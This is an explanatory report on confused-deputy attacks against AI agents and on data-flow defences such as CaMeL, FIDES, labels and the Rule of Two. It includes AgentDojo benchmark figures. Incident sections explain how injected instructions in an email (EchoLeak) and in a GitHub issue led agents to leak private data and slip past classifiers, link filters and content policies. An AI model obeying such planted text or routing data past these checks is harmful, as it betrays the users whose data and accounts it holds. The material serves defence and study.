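# Confused-deputy attacks on AI agents, and data-flow defences such as CaMeL

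## Authority, instructions and data in an AI agent

A confused deputy is a program that holds authority for one party and ends up using it for another. The term comes from operating-system security, dates from 1988, and is back in use because of AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending email, reading files or moving money. It acts with its user's permissions, and it reads text that other people wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. Sometimes a passage in that text causes the agent to use the user's permissions on behalf of the passage's author.

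This has happened in real products, including in the EchoLeak case in 2025. Two agent designs from the same year, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, aim to prevent it by construction. Both track where each piece of data came from and limit what an outsider's data can make the agent do. They build on ideas older than language models, and an accident with a compiler in the 1970s illustrates most of them.

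### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with inessential details changed. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

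SYSX also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system found a license to write in SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every permission check passed, because the user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The request reached the operating system as the compiler's own, so no check covered whether this user was allowed to write to this file. Security people now call the compiler's kind of permission ambient authority, meaning that it applies to whatever a program requests by name, regardless of who prompted the request.

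Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found each one inadequate. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the code. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program state whether it was using its own authority or its invoker's, which would have prevented this accident. But some applications turned out to need more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. By then, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

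Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", with no way to specify which authority it meant to use for which write. The remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. (CaMeL uses the same word differently, for a tag that records where a value came from and who may read it.) In a capability system, the compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies another for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no token for it, and the name "(SYSX)BILL" alone is not enough to open it. Hardy's company later built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle, and Hardy reported that it was usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists.

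### One stream of text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read and write its user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

The application around the model first sends it the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model responds with either an answer or a structured request for a tool call. It cannot run anything itself, so the application makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again with the whole conversation so far. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model gives an answer. For example, if the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to John Doe, the model first requests to read today's calendar, then requests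 to send John Doe an email with the schedule in the body. Once the application has sent the email and appended the confirmation, the model writes a closing message for the user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which bring text in, and execution tools, which change something outside. Problems arise when the same model has both kinds of tool.

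Each message in the conversation carries a marker for its role: system, user, assistant or tool. But *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the application turns the conversation into a single string before every query. The developer's rules, the user's request and a calendar entry written by a stranger therefore all reach the model the same way. Developers can train a model to give more weight to some roles than to others, which reduces how often it follows the wrong text. But the model only tends to apply this priority, whereas the operating system at Tymshare at least had a rule.

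Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its user's task, and the agent follows them. The name suggests a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C argued that this comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. Parameterised queries cure SQL injection because the database engine receives the command and the user's value separately and can never treat the value as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can use training, warnings and delimiters to add a distinction on top, but the underlying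 technology still lacks one. David C thought there was a good chance that prompt injection would never have a cure like the one for SQL injection.

An agent sometimes has to follow outside instructions to do what its user asks. A user who says "follow this recipe" wants the agent to use the oven temperature given on a web page. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) use this case in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* to argue that an outside instruction is an attack only when both its source has no authority to command the agent and the resulting action does not serve the user's request. The second condition requires a judgement about the user's purpose, which is much harder to automate than a check on where text came from.

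### How far the old case fits the new one

If a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description field, the parts of Hardy's example correspond to those of the schedule example as follows.

| Part | Tymshare | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent: the model and the application that runs its tool calls |
| Authority | The license to write in SYSX | The user's access to the mailbox and calendar |
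| Requester | The user who typed "(SYSX)BILL" | The stranger who wrote the invitation |
| Resource | The billing file | The user's mail, and the ability to send more in the user's name |
| What the requester supplied | A file name | A passage of ordinary text |

The confused-deputy analogy is exact at the permission check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a case in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that calls for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can verify who is calling, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the call. Tymshare's operating system had the same limitation, because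 it checked the compiler's license without any information about the user behind the request.

Other parts of the comparison fit less well. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies Hardy's two masters as the person who installed the agent and whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. But at Tymshare both masters had authority to lend, since a user who ran the compiler lent it the right to write that user's own files. A web page has no authority, so anything its text makes the agent do is done with the user's authority.

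This difference has led to two uses of the term. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a party lacks some privilege, the deputy has it, the party sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. The stranger's invitation meets all four, if an invitation counts as a request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also uses this wide sense: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Siu and colleagues limit the term to cases where the agent's own authenticated user lacks the permission, such as an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. They treat indirect prompt injection separately. The agent can refuse the salary request after checking the employee's permissions, but the same check passes for the invitation because the user is allowed to read that mailbox and send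 that email. The NCSC post uses the wide sense, which covers the attacks that CaMeL and FIDES address.

The biggest difference is how the deputy decides what to do. Tymshare's compiler followed fixed rules, so it could only treat the string "(SYSX)BILL" as a file name, and the user could only influence where one particular output went. With an AI agent, a passage in a calendar entry can influence which tool the model calls next, with what arguments and how many times, though the same text can work on one run and fail on the next. Surapani and colleagues add that authority is also more spread out, across users, companies, agents that call other agents, and outside services.

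Hardy's remedy, capabilities, only partly carries over to AI agents. Capabilities would have prevented the accident at Tymshare because the compiler's code would have fixed which token went with which write, and the user could only have supplied their own token. An email assistant already holds the tokens for the mailbox and for sending, and it needs both. If the model that reads a stranger's text also chooses which token to use and what to send with it, each use is correctly authorised and the attack still succeeds. Surapani and colleagues add that a capability for "the email API" is still far too broad. In the 89 sources they reviewed, they found no agent framework that applied the capability discipline all the way from the user to each tool.

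David C concluded more bluntly that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only limit the damage, preferably with ordinary code that restricts what the system does regardless of the model's output. The post repeats a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, and Baibhav Bista. Applying it requires a record of whose information the model has processed.

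### Labels

The record consists of labels on data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), citing Dorothy Denning's 1976 work among other sources, describes these labels as giving the security properties of data for as long as it is in the system. Agent designers mostly use two simple scales, one for integrity, with the values trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and one for confidentiality, with the values public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high). *SPA* (2026) traces the confidentiality scale to the Bell–LaPadula model, under which sensitive data must not reach people who have no right to it. It traces the integrity scale to Biba's model, under which low-integrity data must not influence actions that require higher integrity.

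When a system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale. In the usual notation T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than", and the operation that combines labels is the join, ⊔:

- T ⊔ U = U, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- L ⊔ H = H, so anything derived partly from secret data is secret.

When both scales are used, each piece of data carries a pair of labels. The user's request to send the schedule would normally be (T, L), trusted and public. The calendar contains an entry from a stranger and is private, so it is (U, H). Text made from both is labelled (T, L) ⊔ (U, H) = (U, H).

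The same rule applies to finer labels. Instead of marking a document public or secret, a label can list who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both, so the join is the intersection of the two lists. For integrity, a label can list who may have written the data. The join is then the union of the lists, because anyone on either list could have contributed to the combined text.

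Taint tracking labels data by source and carries the labels along as the data is used. Information-flow control is the wider practice, which adds rules on where labelled data may go and what it may influence. The system checks these rules at sinks, the points where data or its influence takes effect outside the agent, such as a sent email or a fetched link. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a version for agents in which the system labels incoming data, propagates the labels as the agent uses the data, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it. For the schedule email, the policy could require that no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it, and that John Doe has the right to read everything in it.

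In an ordinary program one can follow a value from line to line, but nobody can in general say exactly which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's output. Costa and colleagues' basic scheme therefore gives each output the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. (They mention research that tries to find the messages that mattered and queries the model again with only those.) Once the stranger's calendar entry is in the conversation, everything the model produces from then on is labelled untrusted. A policy that blocks consequential actions under untrusted influence will then block the schedule email, even though the user asked for it.

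### Which steps run, and what passes between them

The solution is to separate influence over control flow (which steps run and in what order) from influence over data flow (the values passed between steps). In the agent loop above, the calendar text affects both, because the model chooses its next call with that text in its context. The stranger's entry can therefore lead the model to search the mailbox or send a second email to somebody else.

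Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an alternative in which the model writes the plan before it receives any untrusted data. For the schedule request, the plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank for later. The application runs only those two calls, so the calendar's contents cannot add a third. They also cannot change the address, because it came from the user. The plan therefore has control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data cannot add steps to it.

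The stranger's text still reaches the body of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that an injection could alter that body arbitrarily, so John Doe might receive an email about an invented meeting from the user's own account. The harm depends on the tool. A false line in a schedule is a nuisance, but if the tool makes payments, a false account number is enough for the attack to succeed, without any injected instruction. Kim and colleagues list such malicious data as a threat separate from prompt injection.

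Siu and colleagues describe an awkward case of this sort, in which a recipe page says which of the user's payment cards to use for the groceries. The agent was going to pay anyway, so its steps don't change. They count it as a violation because only the user should choose the card. But the clause on sources in their formal definition allows outside text whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and by their account this one does. It's hard to write a rule that accepts the oven temperature and rejects the card. A rule for the arguments of particular tools looks more promising. Costa and colleagues suggest that for a message-sending tool, the recipient and the decision to call the tool must both be trusted, while the message itself may draw on untrusted text. The schedule email passes that test if the agent made its plan before reading any untrusted text.

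An agent that fixes its plan before reading any data can't do some tasks. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that one sequence of calls can solve whatever the data contains from tasks where the right calls depend on what the agent finds. The schedule request is the first kind. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is the second, because the agent can't know the steps until it reads the list. If other people can add items to the list, the agent can't do the job unless their text influences the control flow.

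### AgentDojo

Most research on these defences uses AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs, to measure how much protection a design gives and how much of the agent's work it prevents. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud files; a Slack workplace chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has its own tools and made-up data, with slots in the data where an attacker's text can be inserted.

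A user task is a request such as paying the bill in a certain file or counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account or passing on a security code from the inbox. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, and each pair is one test case. The 2024 release had 27 injection goals and 629 cases. The Workspace suite has since grown from 6 goals to 14, partly through additions by the US AI Safety Institute. Version 1.2.1 has 35 goals, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in it.

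| Suite | User tasks | Injection goals, 2024 | Injection goals, v1.2.1 | Cases, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 35 | 949 |

Workspace now makes up 59% of the cases, up from 38%, so an average over the whole benchmark mostly reflects results on email, calendars and files.

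Ordinary code checks whether a run succeeded. For each user task, a function compares the state of the simulated world before and after the run, such as whether the event is in the calendar or the money moved, and inspects the agent's answer. A similar function tests for the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection good enough to take over the agent might take over the judge too.

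Three metrics describe the results. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Attack success rate is the share of injected cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Utility under attack is the share of injected cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack has no side effects, whereas *SecOPD* counts a case even if the attacker also succeeded, so different papers' figures for utility under attack may not be comparable.

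The attack success rate depends heavily on the attack. The standard attack is a generic message that presents the attacker's task as something to do before the user's. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a re-implementation of the benchmark, lists leaderboard results for this attack on models now long outdated. It succeeded 47.7% of the time against a GPT-4o model from May 2024 and 7.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. When the re-implementers ran the same attack on the same GPT-4o model, they got 31.4%. The 16-point gap may be partly due to the larger set of goals. They also note that the US and UK AI safety institutes have developed better attacks but not released them. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is easy to build a defence against any particular fixed attack. They therefore made AgentDojo extensible, so that others could add adaptive attacks, which are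 designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

The benchmark has flaws that are especially relevant to data-flow defences. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports cases where the injected text replaces information the user's task needs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the bill's contents. Even a secure agent could not complete that task, yet the failure lowers its utility under attack. Some of the attacker's goals also need no tool call. One in the Travel suite is met if the agent recommends a certain hotel to the user. A fixed plan does not prevent this, because the recommendation is part of the data the agent processes.

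AgentDojo may also overstate how well designs that plan ahead perform. *StepGuard* (2026) contrasts a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with static task settings because AgentDyn emphasises tasks that need replanning, longer workflows, and third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. These conditions are the hardest for an agent with a fixed plan.

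## Three incidents: EchoLeak, a GitHub issue and Meta's support assistant

AgentDojo's attacks take place in a simulated environment with fictional data. Three incidents with real products show more clearly how an outsider's text reaches an agent and how its effects leave the system. In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's office assistant and on coding agents connected to GitHub. In 2026, outsiders took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant without needing to hide any instructions.

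| | EchoLeak | The GitHub issue | Meta's support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority | An employee's access to company mail, files and chats | A developer's access to public and private code | The support system's power to reset passwords |
| What came in, and from whom | An email from a stranger | A public bug report from a stranger | A direct request from a stranger in the support chat |
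| Action that used the authority | Copilot retrieved private data and wrote it into an answer | The agent read private projects and wrote about them in a public one | The system issued a password reset link |
| Where the effect left | The address of an image, which the browser loaded | A proposed code change that anyone could read | An email to the stranger's own address |
| What changed afterwards | Microsoft updated Copilot | GitHub added a scan for leaked credentials | Meta switched the tool off and promised a proper check |
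| What stayed open | Outside email and private files still met in one prompt | Other private data could still pass between projects | Meta's other AI support tools kept running |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Before the model responds, the application searches the company's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, it searches the employee's mailbox and cloud storage, Office files, internal websites and Teams chats. Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, and nobody outside the company can open it. But anyone can email the employee, and the email then becomes part of what Copilot searches.

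Itay Ravia's team at the security start-up Aim Security used this to get data out. An outside attacker sends an email that contains instructions. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and the search returns the attacker's email along with internal material. The model follows the instructions, picks out something sensitive from its prompt and writes an answer that includes an image with the sensitive text in its address. When the answer appears on screen, the browser tries to load the image, and that request sends the data to the attacker's server.

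Aim Security called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never has to open the email or follow a link, though they do have to use Copilot. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, a question has to bring up the email first. In the team's tests, questions on various topics brought it up. The attack could then leak anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and other search results.

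The attack needed only the retrieval tools that Kim and colleagues describe, and Copilot never sent a message or changed a file. The data left through Copilot's answer, because a browser treats part of the answer as an address to fetch. That makes the answer a sink, and a defence that checks only tool calls would miss it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists other ways for data to leave. A clickable link can also carry data in its address, although the user has to click it. There are also covert channels, where an attacker who can observe whether the agent called a certain tool can learn one bit of information from the call itself, whatever its arguments were.

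Microsoft had three defences along the route that Ravia's team used. A classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions, but the email got past it. Ravia thinks such filtering is inherently hard, because work emails are full of instructions for their human recipients and good collections of real injections to train on are scarce. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. A browser setting called a content security policy allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted the service because its domain was approved, and the service then passed the data on for the attacker, which made it a confused deputy too.

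Ravia compares the attack to a problem on Unix systems, where programs marked "suid" run with their owner's permissions no matter who starts them. A program with few privileges can use a suid program to reach files that it couldn't open itself. In EchoLeak, the email plays the role of the program with few privileges, and the language model plays the role of the suid program. This is the confused-deputy pattern. Ravia calls it "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source direct the model to trusted data in its context without the user's consent.

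The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, classifies it as command injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity as 9.3, which is critical. Command injection is an awkward category for this flaw because it covers programs that fail to neutralise special characters before passing text to a command interpreter, and an email in ordinary prose has none. David C's argument against the comparison with SQL injection applies here too.

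*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls the attack the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but Willison (2025) wrote in a note on Ravia's post that he had already seen a dozen products leak private data through link addresses. Ravia's narrower claim, that earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could extract only limited kinds of data, holds up better. The evidence for "theft" is a working demonstration against the real product, with no known use by criminals. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customer, and Ravia knew of no victims.

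Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Aim Security reported in January 2025. According to Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete. Aim published on 11 June. Gruss said the fix was slow partly because the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Ravia believes that no setting their administrators could have changed would have prevented the attack.

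The following month, Microsoft published a post explaining how it defends against such flaws, though it doesn't mention EchoLeak by name. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its classifier is probabilistic, and Microsoft considers deterministic detection of injections an open research problem. It therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to block their effects. For example, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier leak through images, Microsoft deterministically blocked that method of leaking data and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

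Blocking the routes by which data can leak one at a time stops only the routes that somebody has found. Gruss told Goldman that the underlying flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting fix would require redesigning the models or the applications around them. A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot, called SearchLeak. The Next Web describes it as a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The attacker's text came in through a crafted link to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the victim had to click once. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies this flaw as command injection too.

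### An issue on GitHub

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be private or public. On a public repository, anyone can file an issue, which is a bug report or a request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic, connects AI assistants to outside services. GitHub's official MCP server gives an agent tools for reading issues and files and for opening pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The agent uses the developer's account, so it can read every repository the developer can, unless the developer restricts its access.

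Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated such an attack in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They filed an issue on the public repository with instructions in its text. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read the private repositories and put information from them in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the owner's salary and their plans to move to South America.

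GitHub's permission checks passed every time, because the developer's account had the right to read the private repositories and write to the public one. The tools also did what their makers intended, and the harm came from the order in which the agent called them. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner contrast this with "tool poisoning", in which the attacker controls a tool that the agent uses. They argue that GitHub couldn't remove the problem by patching its server, because the server receives a series of valid requests and the decision to make them happens elsewhere. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that the flaw had no obvious fix.

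The user could have stopped the attack, because Claude's desktop application asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. A user who read the requests carefully would have noticed the agent opening private repositories to deal with a public bug report. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they give no figures for this or for the attack's success rate. The model they tested was new at the time and is now well out of date. Their demonstration shows that the attack worked on one well-regarded model, but not how often it would work on a current agent.

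Their first recommendation is to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs. Where a fixed restriction would be too rigid, they propose a rule that ordinary code enforces while the agent works. The code checks every call to a repository tool and stops the agent if it tries to use a different repository from the one in its earlier calls. An agent that starts in the Pacman game's repository then can't open a private one for the rest of the session.

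The rule would have prevented this leak, and it's easy to check, but it also blocks harmless work. For example, it stops a developer from having the agent copy a fix from one public repository to another, even though nothing secret is involved. Nor does it prevent a stranger's issue from influencing what the agent does inside the one repository it may use. Invariant Labs sold the software that enforces such rules, so its post is partly an advertisement, but the logic of the rule doesn't depend on the product. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more selective version, in which labels stop the agent from posting publicly only after it has read both untrusted and private text.

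In August 2025, GitHub announced a more limited measure (GitHub, 2025). Its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens, and block them before they leaked. This blocks a common route for leaking a particularly dangerous kind of data. But salaries and plans to move abroad lack the recognisable formats that credentials tend to have, so the scan would probably have let through everything that leaked in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

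### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Both attacks depended on the same three conditions. Simon Willison calls the combination the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a post of 16 June, warns against agents that have all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
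- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

This kind of theft works only if the agent has private data, reads text an attacker wrote and can send data out. Copilot had private files, a stranger's email and an image address. The GitHub agent had private repositories, a stranger's issue and a public pull request. Willison pointed out that a single MCP server supplied all three in the GitHub case. Users can also combine them by accident when they connect one tool that reads their files, another that reads web pages and a third that sends messages, each of which would be fairly safe alone.

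Meta proposed a similar rule for developers that October. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
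- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Email-Bot has all three. Meta wants such an agent to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions.

The rule differs most from Willison's trifecta in its third property, because "changes state" covers harm that involves no leak, such as deleted files or a payment to the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues' invoice case, in which a stranger's email set off a payment, falls under the Rule of Two even if no private data leaks. The second property is also broader, since it includes sensitive systems as well as private data.

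EchoLeak shows a practical weakness in both lists, because applying them requires a developer to know every way data can leave an agent. Copilot had property C through the browser that displayed its answers. A designer could reasonably have concluded that it had only A and B, because it was open only to employees, worked with the organisation's own resources and had a filter on outside links.

An agent with only two of the properties can also do some harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a version of Meta's diagram that labels the overlap of any two circles "Safe". That label is too generous, because an agent with untrusted input and private data but no way to send data out can still give its user a false answer, as in the AgentDojo task where the attacker's goal is a hotel recommendation. Meta is more careful and promises only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of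 an injection.

Falling back on human approval is also a problem, because many useful assistants need all three properties, as Email-Bot does, and their users would face a steady stream of requests. Invariant Labs' remark about "Always Allow" suggests that users would start approving these without review. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also argues that human approval scales poorly and wears down the attention it relies on. Approval steps are more useful when they are rare, and to keep them rare the system needs some way to tell a dangerous combination from a harmless one.

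The Rule of Two can't do this, because it applies to a whole session and doesn't track which data went where. An agent that reads a stranger's newsletter and then sends the user's tax return to the user's accountant has used all three properties, just like one that a stranger has hijacked. The rule is still a useful first check on a design, since a developer can apply it in a few minutes without new software.

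### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the product page, which advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions" and listed account recovery among them. The assistant could reset passwords, and by the end of May instructions for abusing it were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages.

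According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, people who had lost access to their accounts could ask the recovery tool to email them a link for setting a new password. The system should have checked that the address they gave was the one on file for the account, but it didn't. Anyone who named somebody else's account and gave their own address received the link. They could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

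Press reports describe the step slightly differently. According to Krebs on Security and Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), the attackers first persuaded the chatbot to attach a new email address to the account, then reset the password. In both versions, the system accepted an address without checking that it belonged to the account's owner.

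The takeovers became public in June, but the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the flaw was open to abuse for about six weeks. The notice lists 20,225 people affected. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, gives a larger total of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents the Times obtained. Intruders breached 20,000 of those accounts, and took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

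Accounts protected by two-factor authentication may explain part of the difference between 34,000 and 20,000, though this is a guess. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound, because some of them could have been real owners who had used the tool properly. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, the lower figure, 20,225, may also be somewhat too high. Meta also wrote that it didn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. They could have seen direct messages, birth dates and contact details.

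Meta shut the tool down on the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the check on email addresses before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Android Authority, citing the Times, reports that Meta paused only the recovery tool and continued the rest of its AI support programme.

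Meta maintained that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Meta's account of the bug is plausible, because a plain web form with the same missing check would have sent the same links to the same people. Willison (2026), commenting on the 404 Media report, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. But he blamed the design, because Meta had connected a chatbot to a process that could hand over an account in one exchange. If the only safeguard is a check in another part of the system, someone has to confirm that it works before the chatbot goes live.

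Of the three incidents, this one most resembles Hardy's compiler. Like the Tymshare user who typed the name of the billing file, the stranger dealt with the deputy directly and named something that belonged to someone else, and the support system acted on it under its own authority. The takeover also nearly fits Siu and colleagues' narrow definition of a confused deputy, in which the person instructing the agent lacks a permission that the agent has. However, their definition assumes that the agent has identified that person, which Meta's system had not done.

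Tracking untrusted documents would not have stopped the attack on Meta's assistant, because the attack involved no document. Suppose Meta had built the assistant with labels and a fixed plan, along the lines that Costa and colleagues and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The stranger's message arrives as the user's request, which such systems normally trust. The model turns it into a one-step plan to send a reset link for the account to the address in the message. The plan has control-flow integrity because no outside text has influenced it, and the address is trusted because it came from the user. Every check therefore passes, and the assistant sends the link to the stranger.

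If Meta had instead labelled everything in the support chat as untrusted and blocked consequential actions influenced by it, the policy would have stopped the thief, but also every real owner who was locked out and needed help. The thief and the owner use the same chat window and may type the same words, so a label that records where a message came from can't be used to distinguish them. That requires evidence of ownership, such as access to the email account on file.

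A few lines of ordinary code that sent the link only to the address on file would have been enough. This resembles Hardy's remedy, because to gain anything by naming an account, the requester would also need something that only its owner should hold. A data-flow system could include this rule among its policies, but the protection would come from the rule, and the labels would add nothing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies more generally that a valid credential doesn't settle which actions are authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

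On a plain reading, Meta's own Rule of Two would have required supervision for the assistant, because it had all three of the rule's properties. It took messages from anyone, had access to a sensitive system and could change the state of an account. The trifecta fits less well, because the assistant only had to give the stranger access to the account and didn't have to read or send out any private data itself.

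### Injection found in the wild

Researchers staged the first two attacks, and the third, the only one with known victims, involved no injected text. These incidents therefore don't show whether people outside research laboratories plant instructions for agents to find. Several security companies searched for such instructions in 2026, mostly on the public web.

In April, Google's threat intelligence teams published the broadest search, in *AI threats in the wild*. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts the archive at 2–3 billion pages a month and notes that Google concentrated on static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections, leaving out social media. According to SecurityWeek, the teams first searched for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers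 to discard false positives, since articles about prompt injection tend to quote examples of it.

They found real injections, but few that looked dangerous. Some site owners had left helpful guidance for visiting AI systems, and others wanted to keep them away. Some tried to get an AI to promote their site in search results. A smaller, more worrying group tried to steal or destroy data. Several pages, for instance, contained commands that would try to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought these unlikely to succeed and judged that most were the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks. None of the injections was nearly as sophisticated as EchoLeak.

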